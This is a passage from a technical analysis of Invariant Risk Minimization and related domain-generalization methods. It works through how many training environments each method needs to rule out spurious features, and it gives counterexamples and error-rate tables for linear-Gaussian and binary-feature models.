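4. By condition (10), another environment has a different ratio ρ_b, and ρ_b g = v as well. Both can be true only if g = 0 and v = 0.
5. The feasibility equation is now Bμ_e = 0 for every environment. The means span all d_s dimensions, so B = 0.

Once B = 0, the featurizer's outputs have the same joint distribution with the label in every environment, so the classifier is optimal in all possible environments. As in regression, many featurizers have this property, and the objective selects a featurizer with the lowest loss. Each additional invariant feature that carries information about the label lowers both the logistic loss and the error rate, so the optimal invariant predictor, which uses all of z_c, has the lowest loss. Together with part 2, this gives the threshold in Corollary 5.2: exact optimization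 recovers the optimal invariant predictor if and only if E > d_s. The classification result therefore establishes which feasible predictor the objective selects, which the regression theorem left open.

### Why the conditions fail with d_s + 1 environments

Condition (10) cannot hold when E = d_s + 1. By condition (9) the d_s + 1 means are affinely independent, and such a set of points in d_s dimensions has exactly one linear dependence, Σ_e c_e μ_e = 0, apart from rescaling. Solving it for μ_a gives the coefficients α_i = −c_i/c_a. Substituting them into the ratio gives

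ρ_a = Σ_e c_e σ_e² / Σ_e c_e

The right side does not depend on the environment a, so all the ratios are equal, whatever the variances are. Applying Step 1 of the proof to several environments only produces the same equation in different forms.

For example, take d_s = 1 with means 1 and 2 and variances 1 and 3. The second mean is twice the first, which gives a ratio of (3 − 2·1)/(1 − 2) = −1. The first mean is half the second, which gives the same ratio, (1 − ½·3)/(1 − ½) = −1.

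Read literally, condition (9) fails whenever there are at least d_s + 2 environments. Any d_s + 2 points in d_s dimensions are affinely dependent, so one of the means is always a combination of the others with coefficients that sum to 1. With means 1, 2 and 3, for instance, 3 = 2·2 − 1·1. Conditions (9) and (10) therefore never hold together when E > d_s. The problem with condition (9) is easy to repair, because step 4 needs only two combinations that have different ratios and whose coefficients do not sum to 1. With d_s + 2 environments, almost every choice of means and variances provides them. After this repair, Rosenfeld and colleagues are right that degenerate environments form a set of measure zero when there are at least d_s + 2 environments, but with d_s + 1 environments every choice still violates condition (10).

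There is a counterexample to the theorem when the variances are unequal. The gap in the proof is not enough to show that the theorem is false, since with equal variances it holds at d_s + 1 even though condition (10) fails there too.

### A counterexample with two environments

Let d_c = d_s = 1 and μ_c = σ_c = 1, and let the two labels be equally common. The spurious feature has mean 1 and variance 1 in one training environment, and mean 2 and variance 3 in the other. There are more environments than spurious dimensions, so by Corollary 5.2 the IRM objective should select the invariant predictor.

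Consider the feature f = (1 + √2)·z_c + z_e. Its mean and variance follow from those of z_c and z_e.

| | Training, mean 1, variance 1 | Training, mean 2, variance 3 | Test, mean −5, variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of f | 3.414 | 4.414 | −2.586 |
| Variance of f | 6.828 | 8.828 | 6.828 |
| Best coefficient on f | 1 | 1 | −0.757 |
| Error rate of f | 9.6% | 6.9% | 84% |
| Error rate of the invariant predictor | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

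The best coefficient is twice the mean of f divided by its variance. It equals 1 in both training environments because the variance is twice the mean in each. The variance is (1 + √2)² + 1 = 4 + 2√2 in the first environment and 6 + 2√2 in the second. The error rate is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below minus the mean divided by the standard deviation. In the first environment, this threshold is −3.414/2.613 = −1.307, so the error rate is 9.6%.

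The feature f is thus feasible and has lower error than the invariant predictor in both training environments. Its errors there are also close to the lowest possible, 7.9% and 6.3%, which come from weighting z_c and z_e optimally for each environment. In a test environment that reverses the spurious correlation, f is wrong about five times out of six.

To find all the feasible predictors, write a predictor as a·z_c + b·z_e and take the inner product of the feasibility equation with w. In this model the result is

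σ_e²‖b‖² − 2b·μ_e = 2a·μ_c − σ_c²‖a‖²

In the example, the left side is b² − 2b in one environment and 3b² − 4b in the other. These are equal only if b = 0 or b = 1. If b = 0, the right side must be 0, so a is 0 or 2, which gives the zero predictor and the invariant predictor. If b = 1, the right side must be −1, so a is 1 + √2 or 1 − √2. Of these four feasible predictors, f has the lowest loss.

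The best coefficients on z_e are 2 in one environment and 4/3 in the other, so f gives z_e too little weight in both. It also gives z_c too much weight, 2.414 when the best coefficient is 2. These errors offset each other, so scaling all the predictions by a common factor does not improve them in either environment.

Allowing nonlinear classifiers would not fix this failure. The log-odds of the label given f are exactly f in both environments, so no classifier can improve on it. Arjovsky and colleagues expected a larger family of classifiers to rule out more predictors with fewer environments, but here it rules out no additional predictors because the best classifier on a Gaussian feature of this kind is already linear.

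### How special the counterexample is

With everything else in the example fixed, two environments are enough if the variance in the second is below 2√2 − 1 (about 1.83), because no predictor with b ≠ 0 is then feasible. Above that threshold, a spurious solution exists and has a lower loss than the invariant predictor. At a variance of 2, z_e alone has the same best coefficient in both environments, a coincidence that random environments would avoid. The counterexample does not depend on this coincidence, because the weight on z_c can adjust to compensate.

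The general case works in the same way. Through d_s + 1 affinely independent means there is always exactly one function of the form

σ² = ρ + p·μ

that gives the right variance for every environment. The number ρ is the common ratio from condition (10), and it has a simple interpretation as the variance that the function predicts for an environment with mean zero. A spurious solution needs b = 2p/‖p‖². Substituting this into the equation above makes the left side 4ρ/‖p‖² in every environment. The right side can take any value up to ‖μ_c‖²/σ_c², so a spurious solution exists whenever

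4ρ/‖p‖² ≤ ‖μ_c‖²/σ_c²

If ρ is zero or negative, the inequality always holds, and one of the resulting predictors has a lower error than the invariant predictor in every training environment. With d_s = 1 and positive means, ρ is zero or negative when the environment with the larger mean also has a larger variance, by at least the same factor. If the variances are almost equal, p is close to zero and ρ is positive, so the inequality fails and d_s + 1 environments are enough. Both outcomes occupy regions of positive volume in the space of environments.

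One more environment removes the problem for almost all parameters. If b ≠ 0, solving the equation above for σ_e² gives σ_e² = ρ + p·μ_e, with the same ρ and p in every environment. Some choice of ρ and p can always fit d_s + 1 environments, but a randomly chosen extra one will almost never fit. In the example, a third environment with mean 3 and variance 4 excludes f, because f's coefficient there would be 1.10 instead of 1. A third environment with mean 3 and variance 5 leaves f feasible, because its mean and variance lie on the same line as those of the other two.

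The corrected count is therefore d_s + 1 environments if the variances are equal and d_s + 2 if they can differ. Counting equations and unknowns for blends of spurious features alone gives d_s + 1 in both cases. When the variances can differ, mixing in the invariant features adds one unknown, the right side of the equation, and determining it takes one more environment. There seems to be no published correction of the theorem. The difference is small in practice. With 95 spurious dimensions, the corrected count is 97 environments and the theorem's is 96.

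### Calibration across environments

The count of d_s + 2 has been in the literature since 2021, as a result about a different method. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, study classifiers that are calibrated in every training environment. A classifier is calibrated if 90% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.9 are positive, and likewise for every other probability. In their example, if 85% of the patients to whom a model gives a 0.9 probability of illness are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the model probably relies on a feature whose meaning differs between the hospitals.

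In the linear-Gaussian model, a linear classifier can be calibrated in all environments only if the ratio of its mean output to its output variance is the same in each. This is the IRM condition for a featurizer with a single output. Lemma S3 covers the case where the spurious features have one variance per environment. It requires at least d_s + 2 environments and that the matrix with rows (μ_e, σ_e², 1) has full rank, or equivalently, that no function ρ + p·μ fits all the variances.

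Wald and colleagues say that calibration needs one more environment than IRM because minimizing the risk removes a further degree of freedom. The two-environment example contradicts this explanation, since the feature f passes both tests and minimizing the risk selects it over the invariant predictor. The difference between the two counts came from Theorem 5.1 and disappears when the variances are unequal.

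Their main theorem allows each environment to have any covariance matrix Σ_e for its spurious features. It requires more than 2·d_s environments in general position, which here means that for every nonzero vector x the vectors (Σ_e x + μ_e, 1) span d_s + 1 dimensions. The proof adapts the argument from Theorem 10 of Arjovsky and colleagues. The vectors Σ_e x − μ_e are the rows of a matrix, which traces out a d_s-dimensional surface as x varies. A full-rank matrix is bad if some linear combination of its columns is a column of ones, which takes E − d_s equations to express. The surface contains no bad matrices if there are more equations than dimensions, that is, if E − d_s > d_s, or E > 2·d_s.

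That condition is stricter than necessary, for the same reason as in regression. It rules out every combination of the columns, while a calibrated classifier with weights b on the spurious features only has to satisfy

b·Σ_e b − μ_e·b = t

with one shared number t. These are E equations in d_s + 1 unknowns, and for almost all covariance matrices d_s + 2 environments leave only b = 0. With d_s = 1 the two counts agree at three environments. With d_s = 10 the theorem requires 21, and the equations need only 12.

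Wald and colleagues also have a theorem for regression in which the label depends on invariant features whose distribution shifts between environments, and the spurious features depend on the label. The theorem requires more than max(d_c + 2, d_s) environments. This is a maximum rather than a sum because calibration is a stronger condition in regression. The slope, the intercept and the remaining variance of the label given the prediction must all match, so each environment supplies several equations. The conclusion is also stronger, since calibration alone forces the predictor to have the correct coefficients on the invariant features, without relying on the loss. This stronger conclusion requires assuming that the average label differs between at least two environments.

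### Matching the average of prediction times label

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, reverse the roles of the prediction and the label. IRM keeps the average label given the prediction constant across environments. Their principle, which they call MRI for "mirror-reflected IRM", keeps the average prediction given the label constant. The practical version for a linear predictor o = a·z_c + b·z_e requires only that the average of o times y is the same in every environment. The invariant features contribute the same amount everywhere, so for every pair of environments

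b·(average of z_e·y in e) = b·(average of z_e·y in e′)

Huh and Baidya prove that b = 0 if there are more than d_s environments and the averages of z_e·y are in general position, meaning that their differences span all d_s dimensions. The proof is the same as the short one for equal variances, with different symbols. In the Gaussian model with labels of ±1, the average of z_e·y is μ_e, which does not depend on the variances. Because the constraint is linear, unequal variances cannot create extra solutions. In the counterexample, the constraint becomes b·1 = b·2, which excludes f with only two environments. The theorem does not require Gaussian features or binary labels.

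In return, MRI requires the distributions of the label and the invariant features to be the same in all environments, which Huh and Baidya list as a limitation. This limitation matters even in Example 1 of Arjovsky and colleagues, where X₁ is a cause of the label Y and X₂ is an effect of it. The average of X₁Y is σ², which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, and the average of X₂Y is 2σ². The MRI constraint on α₁X₁ + α₂X₂ is therefore α₁ + 2α₂ = 0. This excludes the correct rule, and the best predictor that satisfies the constraint outputs zero.

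Huh and Baidya also give a regression problem in which the number of environments does not help the linear form of IRM at all. There is one invariant and one spurious feature, both scaled, like the label, to have an average square of 1. The invariant feature has a correlation of 0.75 with the label. The spurious feature has a correlation c with the label, which is 1 in one training environment and 0.8 in the other, and a correlation of 0.75c with the invariant feature. For weights a and b the constraint is

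a² + b² − 0.75a + b·c·(1.5a − 1) = 0

The weights a = 0.667 and b = 0.236 satisfy the constraint and give an average training loss of 0.29, compared with 0.44 for the invariant predictor. With these weights, the terms that contain c and the terms that don't each sum to zero, so the predictor is feasible for every value of c. Adding any number of environments of this kind would therefore not exclude it.

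The same holds for an example with two binary features from Kamath and colleagues, where two environments determine which predictors are feasible in the whole family. In the Gaussian classification model, the number of environments is meaningful because the linear classifier and the unrestricted one are the same.

### Weighted risk invariance

Requiring the predictor to have the same loss in every environment is simpler, but it fails if the distribution of the invariant features differs across environments and some cases are harder than others. For example, even the right predictor will have a higher loss at a hospital with more hard cases. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by reweighting the data of each pair of environments so that the invariant features have the same distribution in both. A predictor that ignores the spurious features then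 has the same weighted loss in both environments.

Their Theorem 1 is for linear regression, where each spurious feature is a multiple of the label plus noise and the multiple varies between environments. The theorem requires more than d_s environments "that satisfies general position", but the appendix defines general position as requiring the number of pairs of environments, E(E − 1)/2, to be greater than 2·d_s. The last part of the theorem states that general position holds with probability 1 for one type of weighting, in which every environment is matched to a single reference environment. The proof of that part cites the lemma of Wald and colleagues that assumes more than 2·d_s environments.

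| Spurious dimensions | Theorem: E > d_s | Definition: E(E − 1)/2 > 2·d_s | Cited lemma: E > 2·d_s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 10 | 11 | 7 | 21 |
| 100 | 101 | 21 | 201 |

The theorem and the definition are consistent, since the theorem requires both conditions. For up to three spurious dimensions, the definition requires more environments than the theorem's own number. From four onwards, the theorem's number is at least as large. But that number is not enough by itself, as a small example shows. Let the label be the invariant feature x plus noise, where x and the noise each have variance 1. Let the spurious feature be the label plus noise of variance 1 in one environment, and twice the label plus noise of variance 1 in the other. All the weights are equal because x has the same distribution in both. The predictor ½x + ½(spurious feature) has a squared error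 of 0.5 in both environments, so it satisfies weighted risk invariance with two environments and d_s = 1. The invariant predictor has an error of 1 in both. In a third environment, where the spurious feature is three times the label plus noise of variance 1, the spurious predictor's error is 1.5, so the constraint excludes it.

Counting pairs overstates the number of independent equations in cases like this one. If the invariant features have the same distribution in all environments, equality between environments 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3 implies equality between 1 and 3, so ten environments have 45 pairs but only 9 independent equations. The proof also treats γ, a number that depends on the weighted distribution of the invariant features, as the same for all pairs. This is correct with a single reference environment, but generally not with the weights that Wong and colleagues use in practice,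 which differ from pair to pair. With a single reference environment, the same counting as for calibration gives d_s + 2 environments for almost all parameters.

### Why the counts differ

The number of environments each of these methods needs depends on the form of the equations and on how much the proof requires beyond them.

| Constraint | Environments required in the paper | For d_s = 10 | Enough for almost all environments, for d_s = 10 |
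|---|---|---|---|
| IRM, Rosenfeld and colleagues | more than d_s | 11 | 11 with equal variances, otherwise 12 |
| Calibration with one variance per environment, Wald and colleagues | at least d_s + 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Calibration with any covariances, Wald and colleagues | more than 2·d_s | 21 | 12 |
| MRI, Huh and Baidya | more than d_s | 11 | 11 |
| Weighted risk invariance, Wong and colleagues | more than d_s, in general position | 11 | 12 |

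MRI needs 11 environments because its equations are linear in the weights on the spurious features. The other constraints contain squares of those weights, which allow a nonzero solution with d_s + 1 environments. The figure of 21 for calibration comes from a proof that requires more environments than the method does.

Each constraint in the table supplies roughly one equation per environment, so the number of environments needed grows in proportion to d_s. A method that compares more quantities can need far fewer. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) looks for a projection of the input whose entire covariance matrix, given the label, is the same in every environment. With d_c invariant features, this supplies about d_c² equations per environment for d_c·d unknowns, so a rough count suggests that the method needs slightly more than d/d_c environments.

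Chen and colleagues improve on this with an algorithm that works in rounds. Each round uses a new group of environments and keeps the largest projection whose covariances match within the group, which removes a constant fraction of the remaining dimensions. A combination of spurious features that happens to match in one group is unlikely to match in the next. They prove that, with high probability, the number of environments needed grows with the logarithm of d_s, up to further logarithmic factors.

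The result depends on two assumptions that IRM does not make. The covariances of the spurious features must contain a random component in every direction, independently in each environment, and the invariant features must have the same distribution given the label in every environment. In the two-environment counterexample, the variance of z_e given the label is 1 in one environment and 3 in the other, so matching the covariances excludes z_e. But hospitals with different mixes of patients would often violate the second assumption, and the algorithm could then discard features that IRM would correctly keep.

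## Counterexamples: with too few environments a spurious predictor satisfies the objective

The sufficiency proofs do not show what the objective returns when there are too few environments, but Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a result for this case in the linear-Gaussian classification model (Theorem 5.1, part 2). If E ≤ d_s and the spurious means μ_e are linearly independent, some feasible predictor has both lower logistic loss and a lower error rate than the optimal invariant predictor. The objective therefore returns a predictor that uses spurious features, even with unlimited data and perfect optimization.

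### Building the spurious feature

The proof constructs a blend f = p·z_e like the one used earlier to count equations, with p a vector of length 1. Its best coefficient is the same everywhere, namely 2t, if

p·μ_e = t·σ_e² in every training environment e

for one shared number t. Lemma C.1 finds such a p with t > 0:

1. Set t = 1 and let p have any length for now. This leaves E linear equations in the d_s entries of p. Because the means are linearly independent, some vector has exactly the required dot products with them.
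2. If E < d_s, there are many solutions, since adding a vector perpendicular to all the means changes none of the dot products.
3. Divide a solution by its length. The result has length 1 and satisfies the equations with t equal to 1 divided by the old length. The shortest solution therefore gives the largest t, and so the feature with the strongest relation to the label.

More than d_s vectors in d_s dimensions are never linearly independent, so the construction stops at E = d_s.

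Lemma C.2 adds f to the invariant features. Given the label, z_c and f are independent, so their contributions to the log-odds add up:

log-odds of y = (2μ_c/σ_c²)·z_c + 2t·f + log(η/(1 − η))

No coefficient depends on the environment, so a featurizer that outputs z_c and f is feasible. The log-odds are exactly linear in every training environment, so, just as in the counterexample with E = d_s + 1, a more flexible classifier would not rule out this featurizer.

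The lower risk follows from the same formula. The optimal invariant predictor is this rule without the term 2t·f. Dropping the term changes the predicted probability for almost every input, which raises the logistic loss. For some inputs, f and z_c favor different labels and f outweighs z_c, so dropping the term also changes the predicted label, which raises the error rate.

According to the theorem, the spurious part of the featurizer has rank d_s + 1 − E, but only one of these dimensions, p, affects the predictions. The others are directions perpendicular to every training mean, where the features carry no information about the label, so their best coefficient is zero in every environment.

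### An example with two spurious dimensions

Suppose there is one invariant feature z_c with μ_c = 1 and two spurious features z₁ and z₂, all with unit variance, and the labels are equally common. The spurious means are (2, 0) in the first environment and (0, 2) in the second, so each spurious feature predicts the label in one environment and is useless in the other. The vector p = (1, 1)/√2 has a dot product of √2 with both means, so the spurious solution is 2z_c + 2√2·f, where f = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

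| | Training, mean (2, 0) | Training, mean (0, 2) | Test, mean (−2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of f | 1.41 | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| Best coefficient on f | 2.83 | 2.83 | −2.83 |
| Error rate of the spurious solution | 4.2% | 4.2% | 72% |
| Error rate of f alone | 7.9% | 7.9% | 92% |
| Error rate of the invariant predictor | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

A feature's strength, meaning the ratio of its mean to its standard deviation, determines its error rate. With optimal weights, independent features of strengths a and b combine into one of strength √(a² + b²). Here z_c has strength 1 and f has strength √2, so their combination has strength √3 in training and an error rate of 4.2%. In the test environment the first mean has changed sign, so the output for a positive case has mean 2 − 4 = −2 and standard deviation √12, and the predictor is wrong 72% of the time.

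In this example IRM returns the same predictor as ERM. The two spurious features are symmetric in the pooled data, so ERM gives them equal weights. Any predictor with equal weights has the same output distribution in both environments, and the best of them is the spurious solution above. The IRM constraint excludes rules that suit only one environment, such as 2z_c + 4z₁, which has an error rate of 1.3% in the first environment, but ERM would not have chosen those rules either.

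A third environment does not always help. If its mean is (1, 1), p·μ_e is again √2 and f remains feasible. If its mean is (2, 2), the best coefficient on f is 5.66 in that environment and 2.83 in the first two, so f is no longer feasible. No other spurious blend is feasible in all three environments either.

### The distance to the affine hull

The vector p must have the same dot product t with every rescaled spurious mean μ_e/σ_e². It then has dot product t with every point in the affine hull of these rescaled means, which is a line for two environments and a plane for three. Since p has length 1, its dot product with a point cannot exceed the point's distance from the origin, so t is at most the distance from the origin to the hull. Pointing p at the nearest point of the hull attains this maximum. The strength of f in environment e is t·σ_e.

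In the example, the hull is the line through (2, 0) and (0, 2). Its nearest point to the origin is (1, 1), at a distance of √2.

A new environment either enlarges the hull or leaves it unchanged, so the distance never increases. The hull is unchanged if the new rescaled mean already lies in it, as (1, 1) does. With d_s + 1 affinely independent means, the hull fills the whole space, including the origin, and the distance is zero. The hull can also pass near the origin with fewer environments. If the second mean were (−2, 1) instead of (0, 2), the distance would be 0.49 instead of 1.41, because the second environment would reverse the correlation in the first.

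When the variances are equal, any feasible predictor's weights on the spurious features are perpendicular to all differences between the means. The best such weights point to the nearest point of the hull, so the construction gives the exact minimum of the IRM objective. When the variances differ, the distance to the hull still gives the best combination of spurious features alone, but a predictor that also puts the wrong weights on z_c, like the one in the counterexample with E = d_s + 1, may have a lower loss.

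### How fast the spurious feature weakens

Theorem 5.1 gives a sharp threshold, but its second part guarantees only that the spurious solution has a lower loss, possibly by a tiny margin. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe t as difficult to quantify analytically and simulate it instead. A formula for its typical size does exist if all variances are 1 and the entries of the means are independent standard normal variables. It is not in their paper, but it takes only three steps:

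1. Every point in the hull is the average of the E means plus some combination of the differences between them. The differences span E − 1 dimensions.
2. The distance from the origin to the hull is therefore the length of the part of the average that is perpendicular to all the differences. That part lies in a space of d_s − E + 1 dimensions.
3. For Gaussian variables the average is independent of the differences, and each of its coordinates has variance 1/E.

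The root-mean-square distance is thus √((d_s − E + 1)/E). The table below gives this distance for d_s = 100. The two error columns are for a predictor that combines a spurious feature of that strength with invariant features of strength 1, which alone give an error rate of 15.9%. "After reversal" means that the mean of the spurious feature changes sign in the test environment.

| Environments E | Strength, independent means | Training error | Error after reversal | Strength, means with a shared component |
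|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.0% | 100% | 22 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 0.07% | 99.5% | 11 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 7.8% | 51% | 7.4 |
| 90 | 0.35 | 14.5% | 20% | 3.4 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 15.7% | 16.2% | 1.0 |
| 101 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0 |

When the environment means are independent, the harm from a spurious predictor shrinks gradually as environments are added. With 100 environments the theorem still applies and the IRM objective still returns a spurious solution, but reversing the correlation raises the error rate by only 0.5 percentage points. The worst case is a new environment whose mean points directly against p. A typical mean in 100 dimensions has length 10, which would be enough to raise the error rate to 50% in that case.

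### When the spurious features alone beat the invariant ones

Theorem 5.3 of Rosenfeld and colleagues addresses the worry that the spurious solution might differ only trivially from the invariant one. It drops z_c altogether. If E ≤ d_s and the means are linearly independent, a feasible predictor that uses only spurious features has a lower error rate than the optimal invariant predictor in every environment where

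t·σ_e > ‖μ_c‖/σ_c

A second condition, 2t·σ_e·‖μ_c‖/σ_c ≥ |log(η/(1 − η))|, excludes extreme label imbalance and always holds when the labels are equally common. The conditions require the spurious blend to be stronger than all the invariant features together, as it was in the two-dimensional example, where f alone had an error rate of 7.9%.

On its own, f can beat the invariant predictor in one environment but not in another. Suppose the second environment of the example has variance 2. The rescaled means are then (2, 0) and (0, 1), the distance is 0.89, and f has strength 0.89 in the first environment and 1.26 in the second. Its error rate alone is 18.6% in the first and 10.3% in the second, so it beats the invariant predictor only in the second. Combined with z_c, it beats the invariant predictor in both, with error rates of 9.0% and 5.3%.

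In the simulations of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the condition fails at about d_s − d_c environments when the spurious variance is 1 and the invariant means are standard normal. The formula for independent means gives a far smaller number, (d_s + 1)/(d_c + 1). With d_s = 100 spurious and d_c = 5 invariant dimensions, spurious features typically beat the invariant ones with up to about 95 environments by the first estimate and up to 16 by the second.

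The gap comes from how the simulations draw the means. Each run draws a base vector b with standard normal entries, and each environment's mean is b plus independent noise of variance 4. The average of the means then has variance 1 + 4/E per coordinate instead of 1/E, and the same three steps give a mean squared distance of (d_s − E + 1)(1 + 4/E). This matches the simulated strength, which closely tracks √(d_s − E), and gives the last column of the table. With this shared component, the spurious feature is still as strong as the invariant features at 100 environments, and adding the 101st removes it completely.

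Spurious feature means that share a component across environments are probably closer to real data. In the cow and camel example, most cows in both countries are on grass, and hospitals that buy scanners from the same few manufacturers share some artefacts. When environments vary around a common spurious correlation, minimizing the objective still yields a predictor that uses the common part, until the environments vary in every direction of the spurious feature space.

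### General covariances do not rescue the objective

These constructions assume that the spurious features are independent of each other and have one variance per environment. More complicated differences between environments might give IRM more to work with. Chen and colleagues allow each environment to have its own covariance matrix Σ_e, with a random component in every direction. Their Theorem 4.3 shows that the failure survives. If E ≤ d_s and the means are linearly independent, there is a nonzero vector u with

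u·Σ_e u = u·μ_e in every training environment

The left side is the variance of the feature u·z_e and the right side is its mean, so its best coefficient is 2 everywhere.

Each of these equations describes the surface of an ellipsoid that passes through the origin. The solution at the origin, u = 0, is useless, so the proof requires a second point where all the surfaces meet. With d_s = 2, the surfaces are two ellipses. The means are not parallel, so the ellipses have different tangents at the origin and cross there. Because both ellipses are closed curves, they must cross again at another point.

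In higher dimensions the argument has the same form. We can assume E = d_s, since fewer environments only remove conditions. For almost all covariance matrices, the first d_s − 1 surfaces intersect in one or more closed curves. A closed curve that enters the last ellipsoid must also leave it, so the number of crossings is even. The origin is one crossing, so there is at least one more. A limiting argument extends the result to all covariance matrices. This argument could fail only if the second crossing converged to the origin, which would require a direction perpendicular to all d_s means. No such direction exists because the means are linearly independent.

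For instance, if the first environment has mean (2, 0) and variances 1 and 2, and the second has mean (0, 2) and variances 2 and 1, then the vector u = (2/3, 2/3) gives a feature with mean 4/3 and variance 4/3 in both.

Chen and colleagues conclude that IRM can prefer the spurious feature when it is stronger than the invariant ones, but the argument in Lemma C.2 implies that the IRM objective selects a spurious solution whenever E ≤ d_s, however weak the spurious feature is. The feature u·z_e is independent of z_c given the label, so a featurizer that outputs both is feasible and has strictly lower loss than the optimal invariant predictor. For almost all covariance matrices, d_s + 2 environments exclude every spurious solution.

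### ERM

Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound on ERM's test error (Theorem 4.2). If a linear classifier has accuracy of at least Φ(2‖μ_c‖/σ) in every training environment, then its error rate is at least 50% in every test environment that reverses a training environment's spurious mean. Here Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function, and σ is the smaller of the noise levels of the invariant and spurious features.

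High accuracy requires the classifier's output to have a large mean relative to its noise. The invariant features can contribute at most ‖μ_c‖ to that mean when the weights have length 1. Above the accuracy threshold, the spurious features must contribute at least as much as the invariant ones, so the mean becomes zero or negative when the spurious contribution changes sign.

The threshold can be hard to meet. With ‖μ_c‖ = σ = 1, it is 97.7%, while the invariant predictor is 84.1% accurate. The spurious solution in the two-dimensional example is 95.8% accurate, so the theorem does not cover it, even though it is wrong 72% of the time after a reversal. Chen and colleagues consider the condition reasonable for high-dimensional data, where the spurious features together carry much more signal than the invariant ones.

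The theorem assumes E ≤ d_s, but its proof doesn't use this assumption. The number of environments matters only through the accuracy condition, because it is harder for a single classifier to be accurate in many different environments. ERM has no threshold at which it drops the spurious features. If the spurious means share a component b, as in the simulations above, then with infinitely many environments the pooled spurious features have mean y·b and variance 1 + 4 = 5. ERM's weights on them approach 2b/5, whereas the IRM objective excludes them once there are at least d_s + 1 environments.

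### Alternatives to IRM that fail in the same way

Several later methods replace the IRM constraint with a different test of invariance. Appendix E of Rosenfeld et al. extends the counterexamples to two of them.

The first is risk extrapolation (REx), from Krueger and colleagues, which minimizes the average risk plus a penalty λ on the variance of the risks between environments. If all environments have the same spurious variance, the feature f has the same distribution given the label in all of them, so the spurious solution has the same risk in each. Its penalty is then zero, and its objective value is lower than the invariant predictor's for every λ. In the two-dimensional example, this case is the row with 4.2% in both training environments.

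Unequal variances do not prevent this failure. Choosing p so that p·μ_e is proportional to the standard deviation σ_e, instead of the variance, gives a spurious feature with the same strength, and so the same error rate, in every environment. In the example with variances 1 and 2, that strength is 1.15 and the error rate is 12.4% in both environments, compared with 15.9% for the invariant predictor. This result applies to the error rate, not to the logistic loss that training usually minimizes. It also requires the spurious feature to be stronger than the invariant ones by a margin that depends on the label balance.

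The second method, from Bellot and van der Schaar, has a penalty that is zero whenever the IRM constraint holds. Every spurious solution for IRM is therefore a spurious solution for this method too.

More environments would help REx much as they help IRM. With equal variances, the risk of a fixed predictor decreases as the dot product of its spurious weights with μ_e grows, so equal risks imply equal dot products. If d_s + 1 of the means are affinely independent, the dot products can all be equal only when the spurious weights are zero.

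### The two-bit example: more environments of the same kind do not help

Another failure occurs when the linear classifier misses a difference that a more flexible one would detect. Kamath and colleagues study this in a simplified version of Colored MNIST, a benchmark in which digits have colours that correlate with their labels. Their version has two binary features and a label Y that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The invariant feature X₁ represents the digit's shape and agrees with Y 90% of the time in every environment. The spurious feature X₂ represents its colour and agrees with Y 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other.

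Write c for the correlation between X₂ and Y, which is 0.6 and 0.5 in the two environments. A predictor aX₁ + bX₂ satisfies the linear form of the IRM constraint for squared error if

a² + b² − 0.8a + b·c·(1.6a − 1) = 0

This equation comes from Huh and Baidya's regression problem, with a correlation of 0.8 instead of 0.75. The left side is linear in c, so if it is zero for two values of c, it is zero for all of them. Besides the zero predictor and 0.8X₁, the solutions are a = 0.625 with b = 0.331 or −0.331. The table gives half the mean squared error.

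| Predictor | a | b | Training, c = 0.6 | Training, c = 0.5 | Test, c = −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Invariant | 0.8 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | 0.625 | 0.331 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Kamath and colleagues report 0.28 for ERM in the test environment, but their predictor gives 0.30. Linear IRM relies on the spurious feature more than ERM does and has a higher loss after the reversal. IRMv1 moves from the first solution to the last as λ grows, so a heavier penalty on non-invariance increases the weight on X₂.

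All three predictors give the same yes-or-no answers because X₁ always outweighs X₂, so they have the same 10% error rate in every environment. The failure is only in their confidence, which is misplaced. This is still a counterexample to the idea that satisfying the constraint in enough environments removes the spurious feature.

Adding more environments of this type leaves all four feasible predictors feasible and can change only which of them has the lowest average loss. For a feasible predictor, half the squared error equals ½(1 − the average of prediction times label). The average product is 0.64 for the invariant predictor and 0.5 + 0.331c for the linear IRM solution, so the invariant predictor has the lowest loss only if the average of c lies between −0.42 and 0.42. This means X₂ must agree with the label between 29% and 71% of the time, averaged over the training environments.

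The extra solutions exist only if the correlation between X₁ and Y exceeds 1/√2 in absolute value. For a positive correlation, this means X₁ and Y agree more than 85.4% of the time. In the original benchmark they agree 75% of the time, so the extra solutions do not exist there. Oddly, the method fails when the invariant feature is more reliable.

An unrestricted classifier removes the failure with two environments. When the linear IRM predictor outputs 0.956, the average label is 0.946 in the first environment and 0.929 in the second, which violates the full constraint. Kamath and colleagues generalize this to families of environments that vary smoothly (formally, analytically) with some parameters and have finitely many possible inputs and labels. For the unrestricted form of IRM, almost any two environments are enough to identify all the family's invariances. For the linear form, their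 proof needs a continuum of training environments. Much of the difference from the Gaussian model comes from the finite inputs, which can be grouped into a representation in only finitely many ways, whereas real-valued features allow a continuum of blends, one of which can be chosen to fit the training environments.

Smooth variation across environments is necessary. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of environments that varies continuously but not smoothly. Its behaviour changes outside the training range, so even infinitely many environments from one part of the family do not determine which predictors are invariant in the rest.

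They also give a case where IRM identifies the invariant predictors but selects the wrong one. Two features are each invariant, but no invariant predictor uses both. The loss is 0.47 for the first and 0.47 + 0.09θ for the second, where θ varies by environment between −1/6 and 1/3. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the second feature, whose loss can rise to almost 0.50 in other environments. Adding environments fixes this only if it makes the average θ positive.

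### Training data that never reach the boundary

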